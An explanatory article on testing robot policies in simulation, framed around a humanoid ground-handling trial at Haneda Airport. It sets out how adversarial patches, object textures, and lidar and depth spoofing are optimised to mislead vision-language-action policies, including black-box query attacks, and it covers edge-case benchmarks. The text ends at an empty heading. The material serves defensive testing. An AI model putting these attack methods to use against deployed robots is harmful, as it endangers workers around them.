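# Adversarial testing of robot perception in simulation before transfer to hardware

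## What is tested, and why before the policy reaches the robot?

Adversarial testing of robot perception means trying, under controlled conditions, to make a robot misread its surroundings. It tests the robot's policy, the learned program that turns sensor readings, and often an instruction, into movements. Developers often train a policy in a simulator before copying it to a physical robot, so they can test it before the transfer. In the simulator, they can expose the robot to a misleading pattern, a blinding reflection or a person in an odd place thousands of times without hurting anyone. It is harder to know how well the results predict the physical robot's behavior, because a simulator only approximates the world in which that robot will work.

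### The trial at Haneda Airport

In Japan Airlines' *Japan's First Demonstration Experiment for Utilizing Humanoid Robots at Airports Begins* (2026), the airline, its subsidiary JAL Ground Service and the robot supplier GMO AI & Robotics announced a trial of humanoid robots in ground handling in Tokyo from May 2026. They cited a labour shortage, and chose a human shape because it fits existing airport facilities and aircraft without major alterations. The partners plan to analyse the work first to find where robots can operate safely, then run repeated checks under conditions like those of the airport.

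A Japanese trade report, Kaiji Press' *国内初、空港グラハンに人型ロボ実証* (2026), describes a Unitree G1 robot shown in a Japan Airlines hangar at Haneda on 27 April. The robot is 130 cm tall, weighs 35 kg, walks at 2 metres per second and operates for two hours at a time. The schedule begins with levers in May 2026 and moves on to pushing containers of about 1.5 tonnes in the second half of the year. Dolly rotation and the full transfer sequence follow in 2027, and trial operation in fiscal 2028. Five or six people now load containers onto an aircraft. JAL Ground Service hopes to halve that number with robots and other measures, so the robots would work among the remaining staff.

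Little public information is available about the robot's software. According to the airline's statement, GMO AI & Robotics is responsible for developing and optimising the motion programs, but the statement doesn't describe how the company trains them. Jiji Press' *JAL to Test Humanoid Robots for Airport Ground Handling Work* (2026) lists autonomous operation among future plans. Haneda is therefore a good example of a workplace, but it provides no evidence about how any particular policy performs there.

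### From the workplace to the robot

A policy for that workplace might push a container along a set path when told to and stop for people. Its developers first record the loading area, the container and the robot with cameras and other sensors. From these records they build a digital twin, a simulated copy of this particular robot and its workplace. This step is called Real2Sim. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), divides it into recovering the scene's geometry, its appearance and how things in it move. Photographs from many angles are used to recover shape and appearance. Movement is harder to recover. If nobody swings a lever during the recording, for example, the images contain little evidence of how it turns.

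The next step is to train the policy. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions repeatedly and discovers strategies that maximise a reward fixed in advance, as a researcher explains in Toyota's *Work on Humanoid Robots and Reinforcement Learning*. Other policies learn from recorded demonstrations, and some learn both ways. The policy may be a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as a way to connect visual and linguistic knowledge to a robot's movements.

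Developers usually train the policy with domain randomisation, varying textures, lighting, friction and similar settings so that the policy tolerates changes in them. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) traces the visual form of this method to a 2017 experiment in which a detector trained only on randomised synthetic images located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

Before running a policy on hardware, developers can test it in a different simulator without retraining it, which is called Sim2Sim. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in the simulator it was trained in by exploiting errors in the model. For instance, if a simulated foot grips too well, the policy can learn to push in a way that a real floor would not support. A second simulator may not contain the same error, so it can expose the policy's reliance on it. If both simulators share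 a simplification, however, neither will expose it.

A rollout is one complete run of the policy on a task, in which every action changes what the robot sees next. The success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task. If the results satisfy a gate, a set of conditions for moving to the next stage, the developers copy the policy to the physical robot, a step called transfer or Sim2Real. The developers of RialTo, a system that He and Xu review, followed most of this process. They scanned real scenes into digital twins, used reinforcement learning there to strengthen policies, and returned the policies to hardware. Across eight manipulation tasks, robustness rose by more than 67 percentage points over a baseline that only imitated demonstrations.

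### Attacks and accidents

An adversarial input is one chosen or optimised to make the policy fail. A common form is the adversarial patch, a printable pattern optimised to mislead a vision system when the pattern is in the camera's view. A tester with access to the model's internals (white-box) can calculate which changes to the pattern do the most harm. A tester without that access (black-box) has to try patterns and watch the results.

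An edge case, by contrast, is a rare but naturally possible condition that may make the policy fail without an attacker. Japan Airlines met one while testing a self-driving towing tractor. In test drives between 18 October and 10 November 2023, the tractor stopped short of three junctions at night in the rain, although no other vehicle was there. In its slides on the trial, *自動運転トーイングトラクター レベル4に向けた実証実験報告*, the airline says it suspects that rain scattered light and disturbed the lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances. Stopping needlessly is a nuisance, but an attacker would more likely look for the opposite error, in which a vehicle drives on when the junction is occupied.

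Failures caused by an attacker have to be interpreted differently from failures caused by ordinary conditions such as wet nights. An adversarial patch that works in testing proves that the policy can fail and gives some idea of how much effort an attack would take, but not how often the failure will occur, because that depends on whether anyone attacks. An airport can count how often it has wet nights. Passing a patch test is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a better search may still find a patch that works.

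The same form of test works for both. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, describes a test case as a precondition, an input, an expected outcome and a postcondition. At Haneda, the precondition might be a robot two metres from a container with a handler to its left, the input a patch on the container door, and the expected outcome that the robot stays at least a metre from the handler. The postcondition would define what counts as success and which logs to keep. The tester runs the case many times with the patch and many times without, and attributes the difference in success rate to the patch.

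### Why single images are not enough

The older way to test a vision system is to show it photographs and count the wrong answers. Its answer to one photograph has no effect on the next, so this test leaves out most of what matters for a robot, whose actions affect what it sees. At each moment the robot's sensors turn the state of the world into an observation, the policy turns that observation and what it retains of earlier ones into an action, and the action helps produce the next state. Gao and colleagues call this a closed loop.

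A small perception error that persists can do more harm than a large one that lasts a single frame. Between frames, a robot walking at the G1's 2 metres per second, with an assumed rate of ten frames a second, moves 20 cm. If a reflection makes a handler seem five metres further away than he is in one frame, the robot covers only that distance before the next frame corrects the error. If a patch shifts the robot's heading by one degree in every frame, no single frame would attract attention in a photograph test, but after ten metres the robot is about 17 cm off its line and would hit a handler it should have passed with 15 cm to spare.

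The drift can also cause further errors. A robot that has strayed sees the container from an angle that may be rare in its training data, so its next error may be larger. He and Xu note that errors in a closed loop change later observations and compound over time. A new view may instead let the policy correct its last mistake, but whether it does depends on details that no photograph contains. Some robots carry out a sequence of actions while the model computes the next decision, so one bad frame can affect their movement for longer.

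Perception is also harder to test in VLAs. A conventional detector outputs a label and a box, which a tester can compare with the truth. A policy that goes straight from images to movements may never output anything like "person, two metres away", so the tester has to judge its perception by what the robot does.

### VicOne's claim

In *Humanoid Robots Are Reaching the Tarmac* (2026), VicOne argues forcefully that adversarial tests should start once the digital twin exists and continue through Sim2Sim, and that the policy should have to pass them before Sim2Real. VicOne is a security firm that sells such testing, which is a reason to treat its argument as a claim to be tested.

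VicOne first argues that later defences are weak. A misleading pattern, such as a small label-like marking on a nearby object, reaches the robot through the camera as valid data, so a network monitoring tool has nothing to detect. A human supervisor sees only the robot's behaviour, which can look normal until the robot acts on a misclassification. The firm adds that correcting a policy already on the machine means "re-entering the training cycle", and that for faults in the model the simulation stage is "often the only accessible one".

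In ordinary software, the fault behind a failure is something like erroneous or missing code, by the definition Chur and colleagues use, and a programmer can repair it. A policy's faults are in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and an engineer normally cannot find the wrong ones by reading them. The usual remedy is retraining, which is easier to arrange while the policy is still in the simulator.

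VicOne's "only" is doubtful, even qualified by "often", because a developer can still address the fault by going back to training, though this takes extra work. Aljalbout and colleagues end their general recipe for transfer by evaluating the policy in the real environment, adjusting the simulation to match what happened, and retraining. VicOne also tends to treat transfer, which puts a policy on a robot, as the same step as deployment, which puts the robot among people. Between the two, a developer can test the robot in an empty hall with a printed patch taped to a real container. Some safeguards also don't depend on the model. The Haneda partners begin by looking for safe working areas, which limits the harm from a misreading whether or not anyone foresaw it.

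VicOne's account of Haneda also needs some care. VicOne says the demonstration took place on an active tarmac on 28 April, while Kaiji Press reports that it took place in a hangar on 27 April. VicOne also says developers trained the robot in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator, which Japan Airlines does not mention. And it uses "Sim2Sim" broadly, for evaluation across varied simulated conditions, which a single simulator could provide. These points matter less than whether the simulator reproduces the failures that would occur on the real robot, because the value of VicOne's gate depends on it. If the simulator does not reproduce them, the gate misses them, and a pass may leave the operator more confident than before.

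### What simulation offers

The plainest reason to test in a simulator is that it saves time and labor. Recording roughly 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1, an earlier robot policy, took 13 robots and 17 months, according to He and Xu. Researchers using thousands of simulated robots in parallel trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. Perception tests are slower because the simulator has to render images, but they are still much faster than tests on hardware. A thousand two-minute rollouts on a single G1 would take more than 33 hours of running and about 17 full batteries, and someone would have to put the container back each time.

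Another reason to test in simulation first is the risk of damage. Real attempts use up equipment and supervision, as Gao and colleagues point out, and a failed one can break something or leave the robot in a position it cannot continue from. Adversarial tests are designed to produce failures, and the failures of most interest at an airport involve a person or an aircraft.

A simulator also lets the tester run the same scene twice, changing only the patch, and read the exact distance to the handler from the simulator's records. On a real floor, the light, battery charge and starting position shift between attempts. After retraining, the tester can put the new policy through the same cases again. These advantages have shaped research. Of the 59 papers that Chur and colleagues class as mainly about the test environment, 43 concern simulation and 13 concern the real world.

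### The reality gap

The basic objection is that the simulated robot is a different robot in a different place. Aljalbout and colleagues call the differences between the simulated and real environments the reality gap, and keep it apart from the performance gap, which concerns one policy. If J is the reward that a policy π can expect, the performance gap is

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

A small gap means the policy performs similarly on average in simulation and reality, but it does not show that the simulator reveals the failures that would occur on the real robot. A policy could complete 90 of 100 rollouts in both and fail under different conditions in each, and the formula would give a gap of zero. The measure of the perception gap has a similar limit, because it averages the difference between simulated and real sensor readings over the states of the real environment. If most of those states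 are ordinary, a digital twin can score well and still be inaccurate in rain or in front of an adversarial patch, the kinds of conditions that adversarial tests target.

For testing perception, it helps to divide the gap between simulation and reality into four parts. The visual part is the difference between simulated and real camera images. Simulators built for speed often model an ideal pinhole camera and leave out lens flare, colour fringing and the distortion from reading an image line by line. Generic materials and low-resolution models lose fine texture and reflections. Better rendering narrows the difference. He and Xu cite policies that learned from photographic reconstructions of real scenes and succeeded on real robots 86.25% of the time, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

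The sensor part covers the instruments. Simulated depth cameras typically assume perfect geometry and omit interference from ambient light. Simulated lidar poorly reproduces how a beam spreads and how different materials reflect it. Many simulators add noise that is constant in size and independent from one moment to the next, whereas real noise changes with temperature, motion and surface, and tends to persist. In a digital twin with no model of scattered light in rain, the towing tractor might have crossed all three junctions without trouble.

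Dynamics describes how bodies move and touch. Simulators usually treat robots and objects as perfectly rigid and simplify friction and contact, which matters when a 35 kg robot leans on a 1.5-tonne container. They also replace people with simple agents that follow preset patterns of motion. Motion and contact are not perception in the narrow sense, but in a closed loop they affect what the robot perceives. A foot that slips moves the camera, and a handler who steps back to let the robot pass changes the next image.

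The control part covers what happens between the policy's command and the robot's motion. Simulated motors tend to respond immediately and in proportion to the command, while real motors lag, and the manufacturer's firmware may filter or cap commands in ways the developer cannot inspect. Aljalbout and colleagues discuss communication delays and safety mechanisms separately, under system design, but these also act between command and motion. They can make the real robot either safer or less safe than the simulation suggested. A virtual wall, a software boundary that the robot may not cross, can prevent a collision that occurred in the simulator. A delay of a fraction of a second can cause a collision on the tarmac where the simulated robot corrected its course just in time.

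## How is an attack on a robot's cameras and sensors built inside a simulator?

To test whether a patch can mislead a policy, a tester first has to find an effective one. Researchers commonly search for patches in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm at a table follows written instructions, such as placing a bowl on a plate. Its 40 tasks fall into four sets of ten: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The Long tasks take the most steps. Moving a bowl with an arm is much simpler than pushing a container at Haneda with a humanoid, but testers would build the attack in the same way.

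### Searching for the worst pattern

The tester looks for the pattern that does the most harm on average over many scenes and placements:

p* = arg max E[H(p; s, T)], for p in P

Here p is the pattern, and P is the set of patterns the tester allows, with limits on size and colour. The scene is s, T is the patch's placement and viewing conditions, H is the harm, and E is the average over scenes and conditions.

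It is hard to optimise an attack directly for harm, such as a failed task or a struck handler. The harm appears only at the end of a rollout, and an ordinary physics simulator cannot calculate how a small change of colour would alter that outcome. Researchers therefore maximise something they can compute from a single frame. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, push the policy's internal description of the image as far as possible from its normal value. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, do the same at a later point, just before the policy turns its internal numbers into movements.

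Liu and colleagues use a square patch that measures 25 cm on a side in the simulation. It is divided into a grid of 50 by 50 coloured squares, so the search covers 7,500 colour values, three per square. In each round, the program takes one recorded scene from each of ten tasks and computes the policy's response with and without the patch. It then works out which way to nudge each colour value to widen the difference. Both computations use the same instruction, joint readings and random noise, so only the patch can account for the difference. The search stops after 8,000 rounds.

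The recorded scenes come from demonstrations, so the search never covers the awkward positions that a misled robot gets into. An attack that scores well in the search therefore still needs to be tested in rollouts. In *UniTexture*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) optimised patterns to push a robot arm upward, and their results show how much search scores and rollout results can differ. One pattern shifted the commands of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, slightly downward on average, yet success fell from 84% to 25%. Another pattern did push the arm of a different VLA, π0.5, upward on average, but the policy still completed 77% of its rollouts.

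### From the pattern to the camera image

A pattern that works at only one angle and brightness would be of little use on a container door. Testers therefore use expectation over transformation, which means they vary the viewing conditions at random in every round and judge the pattern by its average effect. Liu and colleagues vary rotation, brightness and contrast. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also varies distance, viewpoint and the object's position, and adds blur.

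The search optimizes the pattern only for the conditions the tester included. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists viewing angle, distance, illumination, occlusion, robot motion and automatic camera exposure among the changes that a physical attack must survive. Testers can easily forget automatic exposure, which may darken the whole picture, including the patch, when a bright patch enters the view. Varying the brightness at random only roughly imitates this effect.

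A robot may have several cameras, and all of their images must show the patch at the same position in the world. In the LIBERO tests by Liu and colleagues, one camera watches the scene and another sits on the robot's wrist. For each camera, the program calculates where the patch's four corners fall in the image and stretches the pattern to fit them. As the wrist approaches the patch, the patch grows and tilts in the wrist camera's image but stays the same in the scene camera's. If the program pasted the pattern into both images at a fixed size, the two views could not come from the same real object.

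The program also has to hide the patch behind whatever stands in front of it. For each pixel x inside the patch's outline, it compares the distance from the camera to the patch with the distance to the nearest surface in the original scene:

V(x) = 1 if z_patch(x) ≤ z_scene(x) + δ, and 0 otherwise

The patch's colour replaces the original colour where V is 1, but where V is 0, the gripper or bowl is in front of the patch and its pixels stay unchanged. The small tolerance δ allows for errors in the distances. Without this visibility check, the patch would show through the gripper as it closes on the object, and the test would overstate the attack's effect.

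Liu and colleagues use the assembled images only for the search, which needs images whose colours it can adjust by calculation. For the final test, they attach the finished pattern to a flat surface that nothing in the simulated scene can bump into, and switch off the random variation. The simulator's own renderer then draws every frame while the policy attempts the task from start to finish. A pattern that scored well only because of a flaw in the assembled images should lose its effect in this test. The renderer's flaws remain, including the missing lens effects and simplified materials that Aljalbout and colleagues describe.

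### Why the test needs a random patch

Liu and colleagues optimised their pattern on one policy, FastWAM, whose internals they could use. They then tried the same pattern on FastWAM and on four policies that had played no part in the search. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, which combine the choice of actions with a learned prediction of how the scene will change. OpenVLA-OFT, a retuned version of OpenVLA, and π0 are VLAs. Each policy ran 400 rollouts per condition, with these success rates:

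| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (white-box) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 41.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 41.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 24.25% |

A second version of the pattern, which used another measure of internal change, gave results within five percentage points of these. With 400 rollouts, chance alone can shift a success rate by about four or five points either way, much less than the main gaps in the table.

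π0's fall from 93% to about 24% looks like a 69-point success for the attacker. But a patch of random colours cost the policy 17 of those points, which leaves 52 for the optimisation. The split is more striking for FastWAM: the random patch cost 33 points, and optimising it cost only another 27. Without the random patch, a tester would have blamed a clever attack for damage that a colourful poster might do.

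The difference also affects what a developer should worry about. If random colours also cause failures, the developer should treat them as an edge case, because an airport has plenty of labels and stickers.

A tester can't reuse another experiment's result for this control, because three studies that measured how much an unoptimised patch raises OpenVLA's failure rate in LIBERO got very different results. Lu and colleagues found a rise of about 5 percentage points with random noise. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), Han, Yao and colleagues found a rise of 16 points with an ordinary-looking picture. In *VLAGuard* (2026), a random patch raised the failure rate from 23.2% to 49.5%, and an optimised one raised it to 100%. A single random pattern may also be unusually harmless or harmful, so it is safer to try several. Dai and colleagues sampled one random texture and used it for the whole evaluation.

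### Position can matter as much as the pattern

In the main test by Liu and colleagues, the patch lay beneath an object that the robot had to move. When they moved the same optimised patch to the centre of the table, π0's success rate rose from 24% to 50%. At the two lower corners of the camera's view, it rose to 73% and 77%, about the same as with a random patch under the object. FastWAM did better with the optimised patch at any of the three table positions (76% to 85%) than with a random patch under the object (62%). A tester who tries only one convenient position can therefore miss most of the danger, and the random patch used for comparison must lie exactly where the optimised one does.

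Liu and colleagues also tried six tasks that require the robot to move two objects, and put the patch beneath the second. Only 10 of 300 rollouts succeeded. In 253 of the 290 failures, the robot first dealt with the other object correctly. They conclude that an attacker can move the patch to choose which object the robot will fail to handle. This is plausible, but in this experiment they compared their patch only with other optimised patches, so random colours under the second object might also have spoiled the second half of the task. All six tasks came from Long, the set on which they had optimised the pattern.

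### What the attacker knows

The results of UPA-RFAS, the method of Lu and colleagues, differed sharply between white-box and black-box tests. With the pattern optimised on OpenVLA and tested on the same model, average success fell from 76.5% to 0.5%. The pattern also worked on close relatives of OpenVLA, cutting success from 98% to 6% on one retuned version and from 97% to 43.5% on a group of versions each retuned for one set of tasks. π0 has a different architecture and different training data, and its success fell only from 92% to 86%. Lu and colleagues list no random-patch result for π0, but random colours lowered its success by 17 points in the test by Liu and colleagues, so the optimisation may account for little of even this small fall.

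Patch attacks can still lower π0's success rate too far for anyone to rely on it. When Liu and colleagues adapted UPA-RFAS to FastWAM instead of OpenVLA and put the patch under the objects, π0's success rate dropped to 49%. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports that another transferable patch attack, VLA-Hijack, left OpenVLA with success rates of 0% to 7% across the four sets of tasks, and π0 with 8% to 40%.

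An attacker may not need a similar model. Han and colleagues assume an attacker who can send images and instructions to the policy but sees only the actions it returns. Their program tries many small variations of a patch and uses the returned actions to estimate how to change it. With 2,048 queries in each of 100 rounds, or about 205,000 in total, the resulting patches made OpenVLA fail 86% of the time, compared with 100% with white-box access. On π0-FAST, a variant of π0, the UPA-RFAS patch raised the failure rate to only 26%, from 20.8% with an ordinary picture, while the patch built from queries raised it to 100%. Poor transfer from another model is therefore weak evidence that a policy is secure. The query attack does require sending the policy that many chosen images, which a customer with a copy of the robot might be able to do but someone standing at an airport fence could not.

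Developers have the weights of their own policy, so they can run the white-box test and have little reason to settle for a weaker one. But the white-box test isn't guaranteed to find the worst case. In one setting in the study by Dai and colleagues, OpenVLA succeeded 55% of the time with a texture optimised on π0.5 and 58% of the time with one optimised directly on OpenVLA. Over 100 rollouts, that difference could easily be chance, but the direct attack had no advantage there. Patterns made for other models are easy to add to a test, and they sometimes do as much damage.

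Lu and colleagues also varied the size of the patch. Against the versions of OpenVLA retuned for single sets of tasks, average success was 79.75% with a patch covering 3% of the image, 61.5% at 5%, 39% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%. On the Object set, however, the 7% patch did slightly less harm than the 5% one. A larger patch of any colour also hides more of the scene, and there is no random patch of each size to compare against. The percentages are also hard to apply to a moving robot, because a printed patch that fills 10% of the image from one metre away fills only about 2.5% from two metres, less than the smallest size tested.

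In this study, the columns headed "physical" give results from the LIBERO simulator, not from hardware, for patterns optimised on images of real robots. The success rates without a patch are identical in the "simulated" and "physical" columns, which would be very unlikely if one set came from hardware. The appendix also describes the π0 test as a transfer from physical to simulation. Han and colleagues use the heading in the same way, while *VLA-Hijack* (2026) labels the same kind of test more clearly, as real to simulated. Lu and colleagues tested a printed patch on a real robot, but only in a handful of trials.

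### Patterns on the objects themselves

A flat patch looks distorted from the side, and the robot may turn away from it. Chen and colleagues therefore optimise the surface colours of the object the robot handles, so the pattern turns with the object and stays in view. In simulation, their flat patches caused failure in every rollout under the original conditions, but in only 67.4% when the camera angle changed and 63.4% when the object rotated. The textured objects caused failure in more than 80% of rollouts in both cases.

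To optimise a texture, the program has to calculate how each colour on the object affects the policy's output. MuJoCo, the physics engine beneath LIBERO, does not calculate this. Chen and colleagues keep MuJoCo running and add a second renderer that draws only the object and can trace effects on the output back to the object's colours. At every step, they copy the object's position, the camera's viewpoint and the lighting from MuJoCo to the second renderer, then insert the rendered object into MuJoCo's image.

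If the two renderers produce different images, the search may exploit the difference rather than a weakness in the policy. Chen and colleagues checked this by running OpenVLA on unaltered objects through the combined pipeline, and its failure rate rose by at most 1.2 percentage points. A mismatch during the search also weakens the attack, so a tester with a badly aligned pipeline could mistake a poor attack for a robust policy. When Chen and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, the average failure rate fell from 88.1% to 76.8%, and without the geometric adjustment it fell to 65.8%.

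Some moments of a task also matter more than others, so Chen and colleagues give more weight in the search to frames in which the image is changing quickly or abruptly. In one example, the moment of grasping got a weight of 0.90 and the start of the task 0.20. Giving all frames equal weight lowered the failure rate from 88.1% to 82.1%. This is consistent with closed-loop control, where a slightly misplaced grip affects everything the robot does afterwards.

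Dai and colleagues tested whether a single texture could work across ten different tasks. Over eight combinations of policy, object and task set, mean success fell from 90.0% to 48.4%. Their controls separate the effects of the rendering, the change of appearance and the optimisation, each of which lowered OpenVLA's success on the Spatial tasks. It succeeded 84% of the time with the simulator's own images, 77% when the second renderer drew the bowl in its original colours, 53% with random noise on the bowl and 25% with the optimised texture. For π0.5, the figures were 99%, 99%, 98% and 40%, so nearly all the damage came from the optimisation.

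The two texture studies report different transfer results. Dai and colleagues found that textures optimised on OpenVLA left π0.5 with a success rate of 92% to 97%. Chen and colleagues, with the same pair of models, report failure rates of 28% to 37%, or 63% to 72% success. Dai and colleagues searched for textures that steered the arm in one chosen direction, while Chen and colleagues searched for any large change in its actions. This difference may explain the gap, though neither study tests it. A tester who had run only the attack by Dai and colleagues would have missed the weakness that Chen and colleagues found in π0.5.

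### When the attacker sees only the beginning

Most of these searches use images from complete runs of the task, but an attacker watching from the edge of an apron might see only a few seconds of one. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) build the patch from the first 10 to 40 frames of a rollout and keep it fixed for the rest. LIBERO caps rollouts at 220 to 520 steps, depending on the set of tasks. They place the patch on the part of the image that the policy's attention weighs most heavily when it processes the instruction.

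OpenVLA failed in an average of 59% of rollouts with 10 frames and 81% with 30. Thirty frames would be three seconds of video at the ten frames a second assumed earlier for the walking robot. The extra frames strengthened the attack most on the Spatial tasks, where the failure rate rose from 33% to 74%. Going from 30 to 40 frames made the attack little or no stronger, partly because a patch that appears later has less of the task left to disrupt.

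These rates include rollouts that would have failed anyway. Wang and colleagues report 71% failures on Long with a 10-frame patch, but in tests by Han and colleagues, OpenVLA failed 46% of the Long tasks with no patch. Wang and colleagues limit what their attacker has seen of the task, but the attacker still needs access to the model's attention and other internal information. The main lesson for developers is that keeping full recordings of the robot's work private would not prevent such an attack.

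### Light, lidar and depth

Attackers can also mislead sensors without printed patterns. *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (2025) describes attacks that disable a sensor and attacks that make it produce false measurements, which researchers call spoofing. How well a simulator can reproduce such an attack depends on where the attacker interferes.

A spotlight on the table is fairly simple to simulate, because renderers already calculate how lamps light a scene. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) used one in LIBERO to disrupt SmolVLA, another VLA, over 500 rollouts per set of tasks. Interference inside the camera is harder to reproduce. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a small scratch on the lens or its cover turns a bright lamp into a streak across the image, which disturbs estimates of distance. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey,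 describes attacks that aim patterns of light at the camera itself and corrupt the image before any software receives it. An ideal pinhole camera in a simulator has no lens, so to reproduce a scratch the tester would have to model how the damaged glass scatters light and make the streak move correctly as the robot turns.

Lidar measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse, so an attacker can send false pulses to make it report surfaces that do not exist. Simulators often calculate the distance to the nearest surface without modeling the pulse, so researchers can insert false points directly into the scan instead. They have to limit these to points that real equipment could produce, or they will test attacks that nobody could carry out.

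*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) simulates an attack on software that works out a vehicle's position by matching successive lidar scans. The simulation puts an attacker's device at 100 places along each of three recorded courses. It limits the false lidar points to a horizontal angle of 80 degrees and a distance of 1 to 50 metres, and lets the surface they form move over five seconds. The attack succeeded in 87.2% of cases on average, 3.8 times the rate for a motionless false wall. In an earlier study, *SLAMSpoof* (2025), experiments with real equipment produced position errors of at least 4.2 metres with three different matching programs.

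However, the vehicle in a recording keeps to its route even when the software's estimate of its position is metres off, so this test measures the position error but not where a robot would go. To test a whole policy, the simulator has to insert the false points while the robot is moving. It must recalculate their angle and distance as the robot turns, remove them when something blocks the attacker's line of sight, and select which genuine points they replace. If the robot also has cameras, they should keep showing the true scene, because the policy may detect the attack from the mismatch between the images and the false points.

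Many depth cameras send out infrared light and calculate distance from the distortion of a projected pattern or from the light's travel time. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025), a survey, notes that attackers can manipulate camera sensors with infrared light, which people cannot see. Aljalbout and colleagues report that simulated depth cameras typically take distances straight from the geometry of the scene. An infrared lamp has no effect on such a camera, so every policy would pass the test. A useful test must simulate the camera's own light, the attacker's light, the sensor's saturation point, and the calculation that turns the sensor's readings into distances.

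An attacker who has broken into the robot's software can replace the depth image after the camera has produced it. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (2026) examines this attack in a system that checks whether a user is really at a given place. Its experiments changed only the depth and kept the colour image identical, so any difference in the result had to come from the forgery. A robot tester can do the same by overwriting the depth values during a rollout. Unlike the infrared lamp attack, this one doesn't require the simulator to model light. The simulator only has to deliver the forged values in the same format and at the same moment as the robot's own software would.

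## How are dangerous edge cases found without testing every condition?

An attacker's patch gives the tester something definite to optimise. An edge case can be any mixture of ordinary conditions, and there are too many mixtures to try. Suppose the developers of a container-pushing robot for Haneda list ten factors that might confuse it, such as the height of the sun, rain, the colour of the container and the position of the handler. If they choose five levels for each, the number of combinations is

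5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) simulated 30,000 short runs of robot arms in about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor. At that speed, running every combination of ten factors once would take about six months. Running each combination 50 times, enough to estimate a rough success rate, would take 25 years. A hundred processors would cut that to three months, but adding an eleventh factor would raise it to 15 months.

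Changing one factor at a time from its normal level takes only 40 conditions, and changing two at a time adds 720. Testers can run all of these, but they will miss any danger that arises only when three factors are unusual at once. They can also use the results of early runs to choose later ones, or use generated images, where adding a condition takes little more than writing a sentence.

### A fixed list of changes

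*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven things in the LIBERO tasks: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background, image noise, the layout of objects and the wording of the instruction. It divides these into 21 finer changes. For example, the camera may move back to as much as twice its normal distance or turn by 2 to 10 degrees. These changes produce 10,030 variants of the original tasks, sorted into five levels of difficulty by how four existing policies performed.

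*LIBERO-PRO* by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the task itself or the surroundings. The position test swaps the objects' places, and the task test sets a different task in a familiar scene.

Policies that completed over 90% of the standard tasks did badly on both lists in October 2025. On LIBERO-Plus, π0 succeeded 13.8% of the time when the camera moved and 6% when the arm started from a different pose. Scores have risen since then. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8% for a world action model, 2.1 percentage points above π0.5, and 96.2% for changed starting poses. In *RoboSeed* (2026), another policy's success rate fell from 96.75% on the standard tasks to 80.03% across all the variants, with no extra training.

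LIBERO-PRO is still difficult. The table below gives average success rates over the four sets of tasks. The HABILIS scores come from *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026), and the scores for a reasoning model trained only on LIBERO come from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026). The other rows come from *RageVLA*, in which Singh and Kanjilal (2026) trained a small policy on scenes with randomly rearranged objects.

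| Policy | New appearance | New wording | Swapped positions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 96% | 21% | 1% |
| HABILIS Brain 0 | 72% | 93% | 18% | 21% |
| Reasoning model | 60% | 73% | 58% | 57% |
| RageVLA | 72% | 93% | 59% | 52% |

OpenVLA averages almost 48% across these columns, although it never completed a task after objects had swapped places. A gate based only on the average would hide this failure. Policies that write programs also have uneven results. In *ASPIRE* (2026), a language model writes and debugs a program for each task, and the robot completed 95% of the changed tasks in the Object set but only 45% in Goal.

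A policy can also score well without perceiving much. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle that a policy was supposed to pick up, the arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm moved almost as before. Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks as it did with the real instruction. A policy that ignores its instructions will therefore pass a test that only rewords them.

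Good results under changed lighting may likewise depend on where the cameras are. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera but left the wrist camera working, three policies still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. The close view from the wrist apparently protects them from changes in the room's light, and a humanoid with only head cameras would not have that protection.

Singh and Kanjilal tested more directly what a policy relies on. The policy, RageVLA, receives a list of the objects' positions along with the camera images. When they shuffled the positions but left the images correct, success on the Object tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The policy was therefore following the positions it received rather than replaying a movement from training.

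A fixed list can contain mistakes. Singh and Kanjilal point out that the usual test programs for LIBERO-PRO take the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. The policy then receives the old instruction and fails for not carrying out the new one. In an independent test with the correct instruction, π0.5 completed 26% of the changed tasks, so the 1% in the table probably understates what it can do. In another set of LIBERO-PRO files, which move the target object by 35 cm, half the episodes are impossible because the object is out of reach, the basket is off the table or the file does not load. Testers therefore need to confirm that a capable controller could succeed before they blame the policy.

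### What a list leaves out

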